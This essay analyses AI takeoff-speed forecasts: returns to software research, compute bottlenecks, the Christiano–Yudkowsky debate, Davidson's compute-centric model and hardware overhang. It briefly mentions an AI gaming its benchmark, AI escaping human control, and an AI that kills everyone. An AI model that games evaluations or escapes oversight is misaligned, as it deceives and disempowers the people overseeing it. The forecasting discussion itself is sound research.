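Even if METR's measurements are all correct, they concern only AI research. Tadepalli argues that people who expect superintelligence to take decades often agree that AI will automate AI research fairly soon. They expect the delay to come afterwards, because AI will need data and experience from other fields that a computing company can't generate by itself. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that delay. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, TED-AI is a later milestone on the same curve, so faster automation of research automatically brings it closer.

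ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, turned this objection into a change to the model. In his version researchers first test ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. The share of the small-scale gain that survives is called transfer. Whether the improved score then corresponds to anything of real value is called validity. Judging either one well is a form of research taste.

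ronbodkin separates taste for transfer from taste for validity because AI gets quick feedback only on transfer. A full-scale run shows whether a small-scale result carried over, so AI can learn to predict transfer from repeated attempts. Finding out whether a benchmark gain helps people do real work takes much longer, and a system that games its benchmark looks just like one that has improved. ronbodkin therefore assumes that AI's taste for transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Model, and that its taste for validity improves by only 0.5.

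This version gives a date of February 2029 for TED-AI. When ronbodkin also sets validity to 3, the date becomes June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. Changing validity alone therefore moves the date by 20 months, and the original model didn't include that number because it treated taste as one skill.

Going from a median researcher to the best in a thousand takes about 3.1 standard deviations, which is one year of progress at the faster rate and six at the slower one. But by then AI is making a year's worth of progress in much less than a year, so the slower rate adds much less than five calendar years. It would matter more if weak judgment about validity held back everything else.

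Neither validity rate is based on measurement. ronbodkin bases the 0.5 on the argument that tasks without quick feedback are harder to learn, which is plausible, but the same argument would fit 0.2 or 1. A good test would compare how well AI and experienced researchers predict which benchmark gains will matter to users.

### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

Naam has data on the gap between benchmark tasks and real ones. OpenAI published its AI's month-by-month success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths, and Google later published a similar chart. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure from the one the company reported to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and broken tools.

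People who estimate time horizons from capability scores get much larger numbers. Naam puts them at about nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. AI 2027 also warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from times in real work. A threefold or fourfold gap remains to be explained.

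An error in the level would delay the forecast date by a limited amount. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's four months per doubling. The delay to AC would be shorter if the forecaster had already set a high benchmark requirement because real work is harder than benchmark tasks.

Naam's more damaging claim is that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If real horizons double more slowly than benchmark ones, neither the size of the gap nor the delay is constant. However, five months is a short period, and OpenAI changed its method between its first and second reports. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would lower its success rate at any given task length and hide some of the improvement.

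Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. An AI that reliably finishes 16-minute tasks can speed up a researcher who gives it dozens of them a day and checks the results, and METR found mostly this kind of assistance at Anthropic. SAR requires AI to do the research without human researchers. Naam's figures are therefore a better reason to doubt a SAR in early 2027 than to doubt that Anthropic has already sped up.

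Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam considers this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. In his November statement, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of that pace in the following weeks.

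## The best cases for fast and slow takeoff and what each must assume

People who agree that AI will soon automate AI research can still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive, because they disagree about how long takeoff will last. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A reader can work out what each view must assume, even though nobody can yet compare a takeoff forecast with results.

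Steelmanning a position means stating its strongest version in a form that its holders would accept. To use steelmanning as a test, a reader lists everything that must be true for the position to hold, matches each item to an input or a structural assumption in a model, and asks what would change if the item failed. If an item matches nothing in the model, no sensitivity analysis of that model can test it.

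### Two ways to measure takeoff

According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* counts a takeoff as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Much of the later debate uses an economic definition. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

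A slow takeoff in this sense is still very quick, as an example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI's output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as people do, because over the next year AI's output triples and the total goes from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 as much as people, so AI alone almost doubled the total in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest. This takeoff counts as slow, although AI goes from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years. If AI's output quadrupled every year instead, the world economy would grow by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff would be fast.

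The other common measure is the number of months between two milestones, such as SAR and TED-AI. It doesn't depend on how quickly the economy adopts AI, so it can give a different answer from Christiano's measure. Suppose TED-AI arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters think it may. If world output grew 3% in 2026, it would have to grow 25% a year for the next three years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. So if output doubles within a year soon after TED-AI arrives, takeoff is fast on both measures. If regulation and factory construction times delay the economic effects into the late 2030s, the same takeoff could be fast by the number of months between milestones but slow on Christiano's measure.

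### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2035 either way. In a slow takeoff, AI might already have doubled the world economy between 2030 and 2034, while in a fast one, 2034 would look much more like today. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any system is easier to build than the system itself, so someone will build the worse version first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world.

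In a September 2021 debate on a Discord server, Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's claim that a slower takeoff means AI has more impact sooner. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano's side as a continuous ramp and Yudkowsky's as a phase change. Yudkowsky objected to holding the date of superintelligence fixed, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. If the slow view puts superintelligence in 2045 and the fast view in 2035, the fast view predicts more impact in 2036. Christiano's claim is right for someone who changes their mind about takeoff speed but keeps the same date for superintelligence. It is often wrong as a comparison between two people with different dates.

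The debate also shows why the first step of steelmanning matters. Christiano had described the fast view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky didn't recognise this as his view. He expected growth of around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth that economists would measure. But he accepted the underlying prediction that no four-year doubling would come first, so Christiano's definition identified a real disagreement even though his description of Yudkowsky's view was wrong.

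Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagreed over whether a system that is nearly as good as another has nearly as much impact. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the chimpanzee, which has most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful at science or engineering, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness at every step, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky held that, whatever the reason evolution produced humans, their existence shows that a small change in design can add a very wide range of abilities at once.

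This corresponds to a structural assumption in every model discussed so far. In the AI Futures Model, for example, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a smooth curve in effective compute. Varying the position and steepness of that curve does not test for a jump. Neither man was certain, though. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

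### The fast case

The fast case no longer needs a sudden breakthrough. Its supporters can accept that progress is continuous and argue that it will become very fast once AI research automates itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out this argument. It estimates that if AI reaches expert level in AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such a company employs now. Better software would then give the company more and better AI researchers, who would improve the software again.

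Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to software research, usually written r. If doubling all the research effort ever spent on software produces r doublings of software efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. After each doubling, however, the AI workforce gets through twice as much work per month. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

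2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work from a workforce that is twice as productive, so it takes 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.5, it needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes six months, this is how long software takes to become about a thousand times more efficient:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
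|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as on the superexponential curve in the AI 2027 model. The equation can therefore hold only until software approaches some limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the same condition in terms of the growth rate, which rises by (r − 1)% for every 1% increase in cumulative research. It counts only a lasting acceleration as an explosion, not a temporary spurt.

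Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to different outcomes. The software equation has a similar threshold at r = 1, but crossing it matters much less at first. A pile goes through thousands of neutron generations very quickly, and after 10,000 of them a factor of 1.001 has multiplied the reaction 22,000-fold. Software doublings take months, and moving r from 0.95 to 1.05 shortens ten of them from 71 months to 52, which is a large difference but not a sudden one. An abrupt takeoff requires either r well above 1 or very short first doublings after full automation.

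Chan and colleagues calculate that with r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But if software efficiency initially grows 5x a year, as in Kwa's small model, the equation gives 14 months at r = 1.9 and 40 months at r = 1.2. Efficiency has to improve 130-fold by then in the first case and a millionfold in the second.

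Software may not have much room to improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* expects an explosion to last at least several powers of ten, but cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt it would last more than one. If they are right, the pace would peak at about 1.5 times its starting value if r = 1.2, or about three times if r = 1.9.

### What the fast case commits its holders to

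A high r is only one of the things the fast case needs:

| What must be true | Where a model represents it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all of the research | Share of tasks automated, research taste | If people still do a tenth of the work, it goes at most ten times as fast |
| r stays above 1 | Diminishing returns to research | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Research labour can replace compute | The way labour and compute combine | A shortage of experiments caps progress |
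| New software takes effect quickly | Often left out | Training time sets a minimum for each doubling |
| The chips to run the AI researchers already exist, a form of hardware overhang | Compute schedule | The AI workforce starts small |

The first item has changed the most. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The last quarter or tenth of the work may still be much harder to automate than the first.

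The equation assumes that software improvements reach every AI researcher at once, but some only help after the company trains a new model, which can take three months or more. Suppose r is 2, the first doubling takes six months, and no doubling can take less than three months. From the third doubling onwards, growth is exponential at 16x a year, and the thousandfold improvement takes 34 months instead of 20. That rate is finite, but still much faster than anything so far. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats training time and fixed compute as the two main obstacles and finds plausible ways around both. For example, a company could use more efficient training to shorten training runs, or keep improving one model after its main training.

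A model can also rule a position out. In Kwa's eight-input model, AI speeds up research only by taking over more tasks. If compute and human staff stay fixed, software progress can accelerate only if the speed of automation, v, multiplied by the exponent on labour, α, exceeds β, the exponent for diminishing returns. Within Kwa's ranges, v is at most 0.67 and α at most 0.35, so their product is at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3, so no combination of those inputs produces an explosion from software alone.

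The model still gives early dates because compute and staff keep growing. Proponents of fast takeoff would say the model leaves out the main mechanism, which is that AI keeps getting better at tasks it has already taken over.

### How high the returns to research are

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 covers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they stress that the full range of uncertainty includes values above and below 1 and that their measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

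It takes only two growth rates to see why. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They list estimates of 3x to 10x a year for software efficiency. Research effort combines people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Leading companies' staff has grown 2x to 3x a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3x. Dividing the logarithms gives:

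| Growth in software efficiency | r if effort grows 2.5x a year | r if effort grows 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10x a year | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Published figures are therefore consistent with anything from gradually slowing progress to an intelligence explosion. There are no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research, so outsiders cannot calculate the weights.

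Past progress may also be a poor guide to a period in which compute stays fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from better data and from a few algorithmic changes that help more at larger scales. Companies benefited from those algorithmic changes by training larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main phase of training improve 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x at small scale. If growing compute produced part of the past gains, r would be lower in an explosion that ran on software alone. Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses relied on overly conservative estimates, and correcting those could raise r.

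More data of the usual kind may be slow to arrive. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses computer chess as one of its test cases, but few other fields have frequent measurements of software research.

An r above 1 only describes what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies r by two other quantities: how strongly research effort responds to AI's capabilities, and how strongly those capabilities respond to better algorithms. The condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported uplift that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

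At the 15 points a year that Lifland and colleagues used, a 15% gain per point would multiply research productivity about eightfold in a year, while a 9% gain would multiply it by 3.6. The 9% also depends on the kind of self-reported figure that Tadepalli considers much too high. But Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September that they saw ample evidence that the gain per point was already rising.

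### Whether research labour can replace compute

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If their number grows a thousandfold while compute for experiments stays the same, the result depends on how well thinking can substitute for testing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute K and labour L in a standard economic formula:

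effective research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. With equal weights and fixed compute, more labour multiplies effective effort as follows:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
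|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | About 270 |

If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so equal weights would require an r above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if improving software made further improvements so much easier that human researchers alone could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

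They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured compute directly, but −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

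The difference comes from prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The data on research compute matter most here and are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A different ratio of research to training compute wouldn't change σ if it stayed constant over the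 decade, but the gap between 1:3 and 9:1 suggests that outsiders know little about this input.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate exists of σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Epoch also thinks evidence from other industries, where inputs often can't replace each other easily, should be given some weight. However, the formula with σ = 0.5 also implies that unlimited compute would at most double what today's researchers achieve. Economists fit such formulas to much smaller changes, so the formulas may not hold when one input grows a thousandfold.

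Measuring how well small experiments predict large ones would provide better evidence. If researchers can learn what works at full scale from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the ceiling, but the ceiling would disappear if AI kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller runs. Chan and colleagues consider that plausible but say the data can't yet settle it.

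### The slow case

The full slow case assumes that AI systems become very valuable while they still fall well short of the best human researchers. Companies sell them, investors notice, and spending on chips and research rises years before AI can do all of the research. By the time it can, companies have already used much of the hardware they could quickly get and made many of the easier improvements. The remaining improvements depend on experiments, data from real use, and tasks where success is hard to grade. The slow case doesn't require AI progress to stall, or even r to stay below 1.

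Much of the first half has happened. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan and Apollo projects combined. A supporter of the slow view could even count revenue as evidence. Suppose someone with a fast view had thought that AI's yearly revenue before takeoff was equally likely to peak within any order of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, which would have ruled out 55% of that distribution and shifted the odds roughly two to one towards the slow view. But the fast view doesn't require that distribution. If someone always expected AI to become as big as the internet before takeoff, the revenue so far doesn't count against their view.

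Investment is also weaker evidence than it looks for a slow takeoff as Christiano defined it, because his definition requires world output to double. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow institutions to prevent that doubling in time. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly changes when people receive it, since most of the delay comes after the design. If he is right, takeoff can still be fast even if useful weaker systems come first.

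The second half of the slow case depends on which tasks continue to limit AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how improving some tasks can have a limited effect on the whole. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, the total only halves. Progress speeds up for a while, and then the process that AI can't improve limits it. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as when engineers make a model run faster on existing chips, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

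They also separate the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so software could accelerate sharply without a similar acceleration in medicine or manufacturing. In fields such as biology, AI may have to wait for real experiments. Ronbodkin's version of the AI Futures Model includes one such limit by assuming that AI learns slowly which benchmark gains have real value.

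The slow case would be much weaker if practice on easily graded tasks also taught AI to judge work on tasks that are hard to grade. It is also in tension with itself, because early investment spreads AI's impact over more years but buys more compute for experiments, which eases one of the limits that are supposed to keep takeoff slow.

### Both cases in one model

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, modeled both cases with one set of equations. Cotra's three trends had followed fixed schedules, but in Davidson's compute-centric model, AI can change them by automating research. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* lists the feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up both hardware progress and work on AI itself.

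*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. The most important input for this is how much more effective compute the second system needs than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. He gave these probabilities, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100:

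| Takeoff shorter than | Davidson's main estimate | If the final system needs much less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in three years requires growth of about 22x a year. Proponents of fast and slow takeoff can each state their case as a claim about the size of the gap or the growth rate.

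Takeoff could be fast because the gap in training compute between AI that can do a fifth of a job and AI that can do all of it might be small. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times larger takes roughly ten times as much training compute. If a tenfold increase were enough, growth of 22x a year would cover it in nine months. Companies also find it hard to hand over only a fifth of a job, so AI that can do that fifth may arrive only shortly before AI that can do the whole job.

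One argument for slow takeoff is that AI may be unusually good at some tasks and poor at others. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of cognitive tasks with methods that don't lead to automating 100%.

Davidson assumed that AI would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time it could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, and speed it up further after that. In his simulations, this automation made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. Without it, takeoff would last seven or eight years instead of three, which is still fast by historical standards.

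Newer growth figures make the middle of his range look slow. In Crox's 2025 update of the model, effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. At that rate, it would cross the 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years. If progress everywhere ran at twice its old pace, as METR estimates it does at Anthropic, crossing the gap would take less than two years.

The right-hand column of the table links takeoff speed to timelines. Davidson's median requirement for the final system was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he also tried about 10³¹. Using the lower figure raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from 25% to 40%. Someone who now thinks Davidson's requirement was too high therefore has a reason to expect takeoff to be faster as well as earlier. A model that samples the date and length of takeoff independently would leave out this correlation.

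These results describe what AI can do, not what companies and governments let it do. Davidson expected use to spread more slowly if AI stays under human control, taking around ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. If AI escaped that control, he expected its impact to grow faster than its abilities. His model uses smooth equations, so it can represent a fast takeoff but not Yudkowsky's reason for expecting one, which was the possibility of a sudden jump.

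## Hardware overhang as a hidden assumption

The fast case requires enough chips to run a large workforce of automated AI researchers as soon as AI can do AI research. This is one form of hardware overhang. Few timelines models have an input for it, but the method a model uses to reach its date often implies how much spare hardware there will be.

The idea comes from Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 conference talk, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They examined forecasts that human-level AI would follow cheap, brain-scale computing power within about two decades, and asked how the bottleneck that delays AI affects what happens once it arrives.

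*Why early singularities are softer*, a 2010 blog post by Sandberg, summarises the argument that the pace of progress after human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI on the largest computer they can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so later progress can go only about as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the right algorithm. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. A later discovery therefore means a sharper jump, and Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive late but smoothly.

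A year later, the blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than the AI needed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term to a wide audience and described hardware overhang as one reason takeoff could be fast.

### Three quantities with one name

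People now use "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" for at least three quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Spare hardware for copies | How many copies of a new AI the existing chips could run | More chips, or AI that is cheap to run compared with its training |
| Stored-up training compute | How much larger the biggest training run could quickly become if a restriction ended | A restriction that lasts while chips and money accumulate |
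| Room for better algorithms | How much less compute a better design would need than the first one that works | Reaching the milestone with inefficient methods |

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses "overhang" to mean spare hardware that could run copies of an AI system. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term mainly to mean stored-up training compute, which it suggests measuring in orders of magnitude.

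The three can move in opposite directions. A company that spends ten times as much on its next training run leaves less stored-up training compute for later. It also ends up with a larger cluster for running copies, and if the extra spending gets it to the milestone sooner, researchers will have had less time to improve the algorithms. Whether the company has reduced "the overhang" depends on which of the three the term refers to.

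### A million copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the cluster that trained an AI can afterwards run many copies:

copies = training operations ÷ (training time in seconds × operations per second for each copy)

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its cluster then performs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If each copy of the model needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cluster can run about 1.2 million copies.

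All three inputs are assumptions. The size of the training run is plausible, since in mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Halving the training time to 50 days would require a cluster twice as fast, which could then run twice as many copies of the model. The figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second is roughly what a model with 500 billion active parameters needs to write 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at two operations per parameter per token.

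A timelines model needs estimates of the compute required to train an AI that reaches the milestone and the compute required to run it, and the second is especially uncertain. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, Cotra's median for a transformative model, the same cluster would run only 12,000 copies. At 10²⁰, the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate for the brain, it would run one. The calculation also does not estimate how much work each copy would do compared with a person.

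Larger training runs usually increase the number of copies of a model that a company can run on the cluster that trained it. Under a common rule of thumb, a company with 100 times as much training compute makes its model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data. If training still takes 100 days, the cluster is 100 times faster. Each copy needs ten times as much compute to run, so the company can run ten times as many copies.

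Counting operations gives only a rough estimate of how many copies of an AI can run, because memory and the connections between chips also limit the number. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A model based only on operations would have missed more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research, the estimate for agents assumes that each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in memory. The estimate describes what the hardware could do in principle, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half of its calculated throughput. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips should run only 2.2 times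 as many agents as the GB300, which ran eight times as many as the older H200.

The cluster in the example would need about 175,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if each ran at a third of its peak speed. The largest known data centre in mid-2026 had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's chips could run about 11 million copies and the world's chips about 130 million.

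These totals have since grown. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Google's supplier Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* in August that the world was on pace to have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the number in August.

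Epoch's totals are estimates, because most chip companies don't publish exact sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation each copy needs.

### What a forecast date implies about spare hardware

In the year that Cotra's model gives for transformative AI, the largest affordable training run is exactly large enough, so the model leaves no surplus for training. If the algorithm arrives D years later, and affordable computation grows by a factor g each year in the meantime, the surplus is g^D:

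| Years that hardware waits for the algorithm | If only prices improve, 1.3x a year | If total capacity grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 98 |
| 10 | 14 | 9,500 |

The slower rate is Epoch AI's figure for how quickly AI chips have become more cost-effective. The faster one is the recent growth in chip sales, which would probably not continue through a long wait. Companies are buying so many chips because AI already works. If they were still waiting for the crucial algorithm, and AI were much less useful, demand would be lower and the surplus would be closer to the left-hand figures.

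Shulman and Sandberg's contrast is less clear when training is the bottleneck, because a computer just large enough to train the first human-level AI can run many copies of it. They assumed that the computer would have only enough room for one.

Cotra's equation can be used to calculate how many copies of a trained model could run on the cluster that trained it. Training and running the model both take compute in proportion to its operations per second, so that term cancels. The number of copies is the seconds of experience the model needs in training divided by the seconds that training takes. For her short-horizon network, the median inputs give 3.2 × 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so if training takes 100 days, the cluster can run about 37 million copies. Her forecast has no surplus of training compute on the forecast date, but it still implies a huge amount of spare hardware for running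 copies.

The three-input uplift model has no such implication because it doesn't include computation. Someone who takes its date for an Automated Coder and adds a fast or slow takeoff is also assuming a certain amount of spare hardware, often without noticing.

Sandberg's conclusion about late and smooth arrival also depends on hardware improving on schedule. Two forecasts of 2090 can imply very different takeoffs because AI could arrive late for different reasons. If it arrives late because it needs an enormous amount of computation, hardware would still be the bottleneck. It could also arrive late because companies spend little, which was the main reason Cotra's model gave a median of about 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs. The world could then have plenty of chips that no training run was using, and a company willing to spend more could jump ahead.

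### Chess on old computers

Chess offers a way to measure the room for better algorithms. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a blog post from August 2020, investigates how much of that hardware a better program would have needed.

The test consisted of 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a strong chess program from 2016, and slower versions of itself. Each slower version could examine only a limited number of positions, and these limits were then matched to the speeds of old computers. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, about 2850 on the Elo rating scale, at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor. The estimated gain from better algorithms was about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of computation.

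A second version in 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used speeds measured with Stockfish instead of general processor ratings. It moved the date to 1997, compared with about 2006 for the PC chess programs of the time. The 1997 date is rough, since the post's own figures imply that a PC from 1995 would already have been enough. The post lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions a second, which at the test's 22.5 seconds a move gives about 140,000 positions and a rating near 2980.

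More hardware helped less and less. Halving the number of positions searched lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points at the top of the range and by 335 at the bottom. Better algorithms also helped less on the slowest computers, and the author guessed that future ones would never gain more than three orders of magnitude on a machine that old. Some algorithms work well only on modern hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, reached a rating of about 3000 on a Pentium 200, but Stockfish needed only half as much computation to reach the same rating.

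If a human-level AI left as much room for improvement as chess programs did in Deep Blue's era, the million copies in the example could become 100 million or a billion. But chess programmers made their gain of two to three orders of magnitude between 1997 and 2016, which is only about 27% to 44% a year, much slower than the threefold yearly gains in AI. The chess result suggests how large the gap can be, but how quickly AI researchers would close it depends on the returns to software research. The result also concerns the computation needed to run a program, whereas most arguments about pauses concern training.

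### Using up the surplus early

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought short timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. Hadshar and Lintz set out the best case for this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They don't fully accept the case, and wrote it so that Altman would recognise it as his own.

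They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon, because only a handful of companies, all of them Western when they wrote, would have to coordinate, and there would be less spare computation for a sudden jump. They add that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments usually respond to technology that already exists. Giving up some time now could therefore be worthwhile if it left more time during takeoff.

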